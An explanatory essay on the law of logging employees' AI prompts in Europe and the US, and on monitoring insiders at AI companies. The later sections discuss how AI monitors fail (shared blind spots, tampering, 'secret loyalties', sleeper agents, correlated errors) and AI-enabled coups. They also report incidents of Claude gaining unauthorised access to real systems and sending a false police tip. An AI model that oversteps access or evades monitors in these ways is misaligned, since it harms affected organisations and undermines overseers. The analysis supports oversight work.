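Suppose the account manager's firm has offices in Germany and France and plans to log every prompt staff send from their work accounts. It would keep the text for a year, have a language model compare each prompt with the AI use policy, and send any flags to human resources with the employees' names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and already applies in full. The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, but its main duties for staff monitoring don't start until December 2027. Human rights law and national labour law set further limits.

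### A legal ground for the log

Under the GDPR, the employer needs a legal ground for keeping prompts linked to named employees. A consent clause in the employment contract would probably not be enough. The *WP29 opinion on data processing at work*, from the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection regulators, explains that employees can seldom give or refuse consent freely because they depend on their employer. The law firm Wikborg Rein quotes an exception for employees who can refuse "without adverse consequence". The employer could offer such a choice, but anyone who meant to leak data would opt out.

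Private employers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interest", which has three parts. The employer needs a lawful reason for the monitoring, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and staff's interests must not outweigh it. (Public bodies can't use this ground for their official tasks, so a city council would need a different one.)

Preventing leaks is clearly a lawful reason to monitor, but the firm would find it harder to show that it needs to log every prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 breaks a rule, the firm would store 999 permitted prompts for every breach. Blocking client data before it leaves the laptop would prevent many leaks without the firm keeping any text. The firm's best argument for logging every prompt is that it may have to investigate a leak afterwards, as Eindhoven's council did. But an investigator could answer many questions from a record of the time, the tool, the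 amount of text and the type of data detected.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means collecting only the data needed for the purpose. A full prompt log is hard to justify under this rule because it makes another copy of the data the firm wants to protect. It will also record facts about staff, such as an illness someone mentions when asking for help with an email. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

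Before monitoring starts, the firm would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of whether the monitoring is necessary, what risks it creates and how the firm will reduce them. The EU regulators' guidelines list systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of what is likely to require one. A useful assessment would include the monitor's error rates, since most flags can be wrong when breaches are rare.

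### Decisions that a person must make

The GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissing someone because a model flagged her prompt would clearly have such an effect, but blocking a single prompt probably would not. Purview's risk score can trigger a week without access to Office applications, which is somewhere between those two cases.

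A decision may still count as automated when a person gives the final approval. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if banks drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a monitoring system's flag could count as the decision if human resources nearly always confirmed it without reading the exchange. The regulators' opinion on data processing at work goes further and advises employers against automated decision-making, according to the National Law Review.

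### Forty-five pages of private messages

The leading European judgment on employers reading staff messages concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a private Romanian company. His employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer clients, and in July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, the company showed him a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée. It then dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

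The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and a first panel of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The court's Grand Chamber reversed that decision in 2017 (Ropes & Gray, *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring*, 2017). According to the Council of Europe, the judges found that the national authorities had not adequately protected the employee's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. They held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

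The judgment tells national courts what to examine:

- whether the employer told staff clearly, before it began, that it might monitor them and how
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger for reading messages than for recording that someone sent them
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
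- what safeguards the employee had, especially against the employer reading messages without prior notice

The firm could meet the first criterion by announcing the log and explaining exactly what it records. The second criterion counts against the plan because it covers everyone's text all the time, and the fourth does because the firm has not tried anything less intrusive.

Chatzinikolaou (2017) warns that how reassuring the judgment is depends on why the court found a violation. The court faulted how the Romanian courts had weighed the two sides' interests, but it did not forbid employers to read messages. Another employer could therefore win a similar case if it had given proper notice and had a strong reason. A note by the European Court of Human Rights (2020) explains that other member states may bring their systems into line with such a judgment to avoid similar violations. Those states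 include the UK, which the AI Act does not cover.

### French fines for constant surveillance

The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, has fined employers for monitoring that runs all day. In December 2024, for example, it fined a real estate company €40,000. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the company had used tracking software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022. The software measured periods without keyboard or mouse activity and took regular screenshots. The CNIL also found that the company had not carried out an impact assessment and that several people shared one administrator account, which made it hard to tell who had looked at the data. Botchorichvili reports in *France* that the CNIL considers that remote work cannot justify permanent surveillance.

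Small employers can be fined too. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the CNIL considered the company's modest size only when setting the fine. Workplace cameras accounted for 16 of the CNIL's 83 sanctions in 2025, with fines of €5,000 to €100,000, according to L&E Global's *France* (2026).

These cases concern cameras and productivity software, so they are only a rough guide to prompt logs. A prompt log records nothing while someone works without AI, and preventing leaks is a better reason for monitoring than measuring idle time. But an employee who uses Copilot throughout the day would leave a nearly continuous record of her work, and the text in the log would reveal more than most screenshots.

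### When a monitor counts as high-risk

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", meaning they are legal but subject to extra duties. One such use is monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly, to cover systems that systematically monitor *or* evaluate workers, and they include following workplace rules in "behaviour". The draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example.

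It also excludes from this category any system that the employer uses purely to protect property and company assets, or exclusively to meet an outside legal duty. A system that helps staff avoid mistakes, such as sending information to the wrong person, falls outside it too, as long as the system flags the problem only to the worker.

| Monitor | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
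| Fixed patterns, such as card numbers | Probably not | Simple rules written by people generally do not count as AI under the Act |
| Classifier that warns only the employee | No | It supports the worker and tells nobody else |
| DLP classifier that blocks client data and alerts security staff | Probably not, if that is its only use | It protects company assets |
| The same classifier, with alerts sent to human resources for discipline | Probably yes | It checks whether staff follow workplace rules |
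| Personal risk score | Probably yes | It profiles employees |

The firm's plan matches the fourth row. Having a person review each flag would not change the classification, because the draft classifies a system by its purpose. Splitting the plan into a "neutral" classifier and a separate scoring tool would not change it either, because the Commission would assess the two as one system.

The risk score is the clearest case, though a vendor could argue that its only purpose is to protect company data. The draft does not say how the exception for company assets applies to a tool that protects them by scoring people. The AI Act separately exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) draws the same conclusion about monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring.

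An employer can also take on a vendor's duties by changing what a product is used for. If a vendor sells a classifier only for preventing leaks and the employer starts using it to evaluate staff, the employer may legally become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to document and test the system itself.

### What high-risk status requires, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the main duties for employers. Employers must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. Before using the system at work, they must tell the affected workers and their representatives. If the system helps to make decisions about people, they must tell those people too.

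Vendors would have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which could fill the gap in Microsoft's documentation for Purview.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had appeared by then.

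Even after that date, the duties apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. A private firm that installs its monitor in 2027 might avoid them for years. It is unclear how the rule on design changes will apply to online software that vendors update every few weeks. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and they may change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

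### Inferring emotions from a prompt

Emotion recognition in workplaces has been illegal since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and the Omnibus did not postpone the ban. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types. Software that infers anger from how hard an employee hits the keys would therefore be banned. The guidelines don't treat the words an employee writes as biometric data, so the ban would not cover software that infers emotions from text, such as Microsoft's classifier for "emotional outbursts", which can scan Copilot prompts.

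This line is questionable, because a written complaint about a manager may reveal more than a frown does. To scan text for anger lawfully, an employer would still have to show under the GDPR that the scanning was necessary. The system could also count as high-risk because it evaluates behaviour.

### Records that employers must keep

Other rules lead employers to keep more records. The GDPR requires them to secure personal data and usually to report a leak within 72 hours, which is difficult without a log. Using AI to sort CVs is also a high-risk use, so employers whose recruiters do this will have to keep the system's logs and assign someone competent to oversee it.

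These duties conflict with privacy law less than they seem to. The six-month rule applies to the logs a high-risk system generates, so a firm cannot use it to justify keeping every prompt sent to an ordinary chatbot. Data protection law can also override the rule. The AI Act's duty on staff training does not require surveillance either. Since the Omnibus, employers must take measures to support staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

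The conflict arises when an employer wants to check whether its human overseers are doing their job. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system looks for hiring decisions that depart from past patterns and evaluates the recruiters who made them. The Commission treats this as profiling, so the system does not qualify for the exemption for low-risk tasks. An employer could check a sample of decisions without scoring the recruiters, but this would make it harder to spot a recruiter who approves everything.

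### A German veto and a French opinion

The AI Act leaves existing duties to consult workers in place, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*. In Germany, staff can elect a works council, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

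In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled on a company that let staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The court held that the works council could not veto this as a form of monitoring, because the employer could not see what staff typed. That reasoning no longer applies once an employer logs the prompts.

The council and the employer usually settle the details in a written works agreement. It might specify who can open the log, how long the firm keeps it, and whether the firm can use it in disciplinary cases. The agreement cannot authorise monitoring that the GDPR forbids. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that works agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that courts can fully review the agreements.

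German courts may also refuse to consider evidence from unlawful monitoring. In 2017, the Federal Labour Court rejected evidence from a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke, because the employer had no specific suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it installed the program. Browser extensions that capture prompts as people type them record less than a keylogger, but an employer that used one to monitor all staff could face the same objection.

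In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their staff committee before they introduce a way of monitoring staff. They must also inform each employee. The committee's opinion is not binding, so an employer can go ahead after a negative one, but it risks a court order if it starts before the consultation ends. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools that it was testing before the consultation had ended.

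### The United States

In American law, the legality of monitoring depends mainly on whether the employer gave notice, and much less often on whether the monitoring was necessary. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally lets employers monitor their own systems if staff consent, and a signed handbook often counts as consent. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice of electronic monitoring. California is closer to Europe, because its privacy law gives employees rights over their data. Regulations approved there in 2025 require risk assessments for some automated analysis of workers. From January 2027, they also require larger businesses to give notice before letting software replace human judgement in decisions such as dismissal.

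US federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union, and employers may not spy on that activity. An employer could therefore have problems if its logs captured an employee using Copilot to draft a joint complaint. In 2022, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, proposed presuming intrusive monitoring unlawful if it would deter such activity. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Unionised employers may have to bargain over new monitoring, but most private-sector workers have no union and no equivalent of a works council. In most states, the firm could probably log every prompt after giving staff clear written notice.

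### The version most likely to be lawful

In Europe, the firm would be on much safer ground with a narrower plan:

- Software checks prompts for client data as staff send them, and warns the employee or blocks the prompt.
- For ordinary prompts, the firm keeps no text. It records only the time, the tool and any type of sensitive data detected, and deletes these records after a short fixed period.
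- It keeps the text of a prompt only when there are signs of a serious leak, and two named people must agree before anyone reads it.
- Nobody receives a personal risk score, and managers do not see how much each person uses AI.
- Discipline follows only after a person has investigated and the employee has seen the evidence and replied.
- The firm completes an impact assessment, tells staff exactly what it records, and reaches a works agreement in Germany and consults the committee in France before it switches anything on.

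This version would catch fewer breaches, because if the classifier missed a pasted contract, the firm would have no text to search later. Agent Detector, which Canale and Soulis designed to show employees a notice without reading their prompts, involves a similar compromise.

The second and third points are still open to challenge, because no law sets how long an employer may keep such records or how strong the signs of a leak must be. No European court appears to have ruled on routine prompt logging. Bărbulescu's messages went to other people, so a court would also have to decide whether a prompt to a chatbot is "correspondence" or only part of private life. No court has decided whether a leak-prevention tool becomes high-risk the first time an employer uses one of its alerts to discipline someone, either. The firm could avoid this question by never using the alerts for discipline, but it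 would then need other evidence against an employee who leaked data on purpose.

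## Monitoring insiders at AI companies, and who checks the monitor

Some staff at AI companies use models that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Internal versions may also have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that leading developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Someone who misused such a model could do far more damage than an account manager who pastes a contract into ChatGPT.

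### Comparing requests with a person's job

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a way to monitor these insiders in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They fear that a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Such AI was far beyond anything available when they wrote in April 2025. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. A chief executive could, for example, have AI systems secretly train the next generation of models to obey him, and outsiders might not notice until those models were already in use.

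The paper therefore recommends that developers log how people use their models and review patterns of activity alongside each person's role and duties. The role matters because the same request can be normal for one person and alarming for another. People look for weaknesses in software both to repair them and to exploit them. A security engineer who asks a model to find weaknesses in the company's servers is probably doing her job, but the same request from someone in the finance team would need an explanation.

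This comparison works worst for the people the authors fear most. A chief executive's duties touch almost everything the company does, so few requests would look out of place.

### Live monitoring and later review

Real-time monitoring can stop a dangerous request before the model answers it, but some misuse looks like ordinary work in any single session. Lobbying is legal, for instance, and so is asking a model to plan it. The authors point out that a pattern may become clear only over many sessions, so someone needs to review the logs. That review can connect requests a person made weeks apart, but only after the model has answered them.

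The paper also recommends that several parties monitor the use of the most dangerous capabilities. A single reviewer can make mistakes, give in to pressure from a superior or take part in the misuse. With several reviewers, an insider would have to win over or deceive all of them. The reviewers would need help from AI, since a large developer produces far more records than people can read, which again raises the question of whether to trust an AI monitor.

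The paper also proposes that AI systems alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. An ordinary flag goes to the company's own security staff, who may work for the person it concerns. An alert to an outside body avoids this, but false alarms would be a serious problem because real attempts should be extremely rare. Suppose staff send a million requests, one of which seeks help with a coup. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would send about 100 false alerts, each of which might reveal company secrets or accuse someone of a grave crime.

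### Proposals from Apollo Research and IAPS

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes starting with limits on who can use the models. Each employee's level of access would depend on what they need, and perhaps on a security clearance. A dedicated team and a board would supervise internal use and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also tell selected staff and government agencies what a model can do before employees start using it.

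The report gives as much weight to risks from the models as to risks from staff. It warns that a developer could unknowingly give its research work to "scheming" AI, which covertly pursues its own goals. A log that links each action to a person would help little if the model acted on its own initiative, so the developer would also need an audit trail of the model's actions.

In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney of IAPS focus more on outside attackers, including foreign states, who might steal, misuse or sabotage a model before its release. They want AI companies to learn from security practices in nuclear and biological research, and the US government to find out more about internal systems. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would include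 indicators of insider threats and be mainly for regulators to read in confidence. Confidentiality seems sensible, since a public account of what a company can detect would also help the people it is trying to catch.

### What the law requires of internal use

Developers already have some legal duties. The table shows the main ones as of January 2026, based on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
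|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular duties | Summaries of internal use every quarter, and a yearly review of the company's own safety framework | The same | A safety framework, and a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required for serious incidents throughout a model's life |

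These duties leave developers a lot of discretion. Both state laws use "extensively" to determine when internal use counts, but neither defines the word. In the EU, the developer itself decides which changes to a model are material. California protects certain employees who report problems, but New York's law does not.

Kwon and Casper also find that neither state law provides for independent verification. Regulators receive summaries of the risks but not the test data behind them. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. A developer could tell California that it monitors its staff, and the state would have no routine way to find out how well the monitor works. Nothing in the comparison suggests that any of these laws requires a developer to check employees' requests against their roles.

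A company can make stricter promises of its own, but it can also change them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for adding a "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### Four ways a monitor can fail

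The recursive trust problem is that an AI monitor and the people who run it also need checking. It covers four kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A monitor can make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose the account manager asks an AI agent to send a consultant all the non-confidential files in a client folder. The agent overlooks a confidentiality clause and sends the contract. If the monitor runs on the same model, it may overlook the clause too. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, even if both systems work well most of the time.

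Someone may also have tampered with the monitor. Forethought warns that an AI could have "secret loyalties", serving one person while appearing to serve everyone. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. If one AI project were far ahead of all others, Forethought says, its audits of its own models would be unreliable, partly because "the AI systems implementing the audit might themselves have secret loyalties".

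They recommend taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the model, but not a loyalty that someone had already trained into it. Hash chains have a similar limit, because they cannot reveal that an entry was never written.

Even if the monitor works perfectly, the people it should watch may control it. They can raise its threshold, exempt themselves or decide who reads the alerts. CISA's acting director got an exception to the agency's ChatGPT block from people who worked for him. Forethought argues that security must hold against even the most senior executives, but accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. It responds that a leader cannot remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and would find well-established ones difficult to remove. It also suggests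 that leaders might never consider seizing power unless they saw an opportunity. This is plausible, but nobody has tested whether such safeguards would stop a determined chief executive.

Finally, the stored logs could be stolen. A full record of what researchers asked a model would be a good guide to the company's secrets, so thieves who want an unreleased model would presumably want this record too. The company itself might also use the logs for other purposes, much as OpenAI reportedly searches staff messages for leakers. Better monitoring can increase these risks, because catching more violations may require storing more data.

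### Why a second monitor may add little

An obvious remedy is to add a second monitor. Apollo's report recommends a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch some of what the others miss. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards miss the same things.

Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *p* of breaches. If their errors are independent, both miss a share *p*². If the errors have a correlation of *r*, it is defined as:

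*r* = (share that both miss − *p*²) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging gives:

share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If each monitor misses 10% of breaches (*p* = 0.1), 1% of breaches get past both when *r* is 0. When *r* is 0.5, 5.5% get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The table shows the results for 1,000 breaches, of which the first monitor alone would miss 100.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Caught only by the second monitor |
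|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

If two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second monitor cuts the number of missed breaches by less than half. A buyer who assumed the misses were independent would expect a cut of nine-tenths.

The second monitor also raises false alarms. The firm in the earlier example has 100,000 prompts a day, 100 breaches, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose it adds another monitor with the same error rates and investigates anything that either one flags. If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their false alarms, the firm catches four or five more breaches a day and gets about 495 more false alerts.

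The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and an employer would find the true figure hard to measure. In a test with 100 planted breaches, about one should get past both monitors if their errors are independent, and five or six if the correlation is 0.5. Counts this small give only a rough estimate of the correlation.

A low average correlation between two monitors' errors can also hide the worst case. The monitors might make almost independent errors on pasted contracts but both ignore every request from one executive, because he or she influenced how the company trained them. A test that used only ordinary breaches would not reveal this.

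### Reading a random sample

People can read a random sample of the prompts that the monitor did not flag, so that nobody can predict which ones they will read. These readers' errors should differ from the monitor's more than another AI's would.

Breaches are rare, so a random sample can easily miss them. Suppose reviewers read 300 random unflagged prompts and find no breach. The share of breaches among all unflagged prompts could still be as high as about 1%, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule of thumb. If the share were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

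In the example with a single monitor, about 98,900 prompts go unflagged each day, and ten of them are breaches. A bound of 1% allows for nearly 990 breaches, so the clean sample cannot show whether the monitor misses ten a day or several hundred. A sample of 300 prompts has only about a 3% chance of including any of the ten.

Reviewers would have to read 30,000 prompts and find no breaches to bring the bound down to 0.01%, which is about the true share in this example. At a minute per prompt, that would take 500 hours. The bound also holds only if the reviewers recognise every breach they read.

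Sampling works much better on a small group of high-risk uses. If staff used a helpful-only model in 300 sessions a month, reviewers could read them all. Reviewers could still misjudge a request that looked like normal security research, but they would not depend on the monitor to choose what they read.

### Rival suppliers and divided control

Buying the second monitor from a different company should make the two monitors less likely to make the same errors. It would also make tampering harder, because an insider would have to corrupt systems at two companies. Forethought suggests that developers with similarly capable models could have their AI systems monitor each other in high-stakes settings, but says this would not work if one developer had a large lead.

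Models from rival companies may have learned from much of the same text, so their errors may still overlap. A rival's model would also have to read sensitive records to monitor staff, which gives attackers one more place to steal them from. An ordinary employer could accept this risk more easily than an AI company whose secrets the rival wants.

Dividing control within the company addresses a different failure, in which an executive controls the system that monitors them. Forethought recommends that different teams handle different stages of AI development, and that several people approve access to unrestricted models. This works only if those people are independent of one another, so it fails if one person holds every role, as Purview allows.

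Someone also has to check whether the division holds in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board instead of to the managers they examine. These auditors could test whether the company's access controls, logs and monitoring work in daily use. The company could employ them, hire outsiders or combine the two. Outsiders are more independent but pose a greater security risk than employees. The paper also notes that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a founder-led company. Reporting to the board does little to protect their independence if the founder also controls the board.

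Auditors also need to see the logs. More technical access lets them give better assurance but makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how much access auditors get or how long they have it, or having them work in a closed environment.

### What outside reviewers can see

The work of METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, is a real-world test of outside review. Its reviews focus more on whether AI models might misbehave than on whether staff do, but anyone checking on staff would have the same problem getting access to company records.

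In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

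METR based its review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still cannot examine those examples and has to rely on METR's judgement.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The criticism was published, but a company might use its veto if a review found something much worse.

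METR got better terms for its next review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

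In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Amodei has compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority Anthropic allows it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties could not audit the company.

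Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, but METR can find problems and publish them, and it has done so. Access to several companies might make it less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside AI companies.

### Incidents that Anthropic found late

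On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and by 30 July it had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

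That search used an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed some others in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

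People could not have done this search alone, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take one person about 77 working years. But the search relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct, so the judge and the model being judged could share a blind spot. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but weak evidence that the search would find others, because a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. The test was also easier if the search's designers already knew what the four incidents looked like.

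On 9 October, Anthropic reported a set of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes actions that Claude should not have taken on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

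Anthropic named none of the organisations and left out some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each agency, so the agencies can compare Anthropic's account with their own website records, but the public can't. Even the agencies can confirm only the incidents Anthropic told them about, and no outsider can tell from the report whether the list is complete.

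A detector can also have a gap for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

### Checking what the monitor finds

People may not need to trust the monitor fully if they can check its findings. If a monitor flags an engineer's request, a reviewer can open the record, compare the request with the engineer's duties and ask her to explain. A mistaken or even malicious monitor can then waste the reviewer's time, but it cannot prove a breach by itself.

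This works well against false alarms, provided that nobody has altered the record, the reviewer reads it properly and the engineer can respond.

It helps much less with missed breaches, because a missed breach produces no finding to check. An employer has to look for missed breaches by other means, such as a planted test file or a separate record of the same events. Anthropic made its late discoveries partly by chance, through OpenAI's disclosure and the work of preparing files for METR.

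Public use can reveal problems too. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and there is no such evidence for a model that only staff can use.

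Forethought also recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers, in case other safeguards fail. A colleague may notice something that no monitor recorded. But Forethought expects AI to replace many staff at AI companies, which would leave fewer colleagues to notice what monitors miss.
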